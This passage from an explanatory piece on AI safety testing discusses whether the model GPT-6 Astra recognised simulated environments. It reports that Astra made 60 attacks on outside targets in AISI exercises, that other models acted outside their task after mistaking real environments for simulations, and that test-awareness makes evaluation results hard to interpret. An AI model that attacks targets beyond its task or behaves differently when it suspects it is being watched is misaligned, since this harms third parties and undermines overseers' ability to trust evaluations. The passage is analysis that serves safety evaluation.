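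Recognising a test could also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may be careless because it expects no real harm. In AISI's exercises, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded that they were fake, the 60 attacks would be much weaker evidence of danger in real use. AISI is running further experiments to find out whether this was the case. It also points out that models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their task.

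This uncertainty affects comparisons between successive models. Mowshowitz expects safety tests to become more misleading over time, and concludes that similar scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra mean that OpenAI is losing ground. That conclusion is reasonable if models mostly behave better when they recognise a test, but not if recognition often makes them careless. Apollo, which had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.
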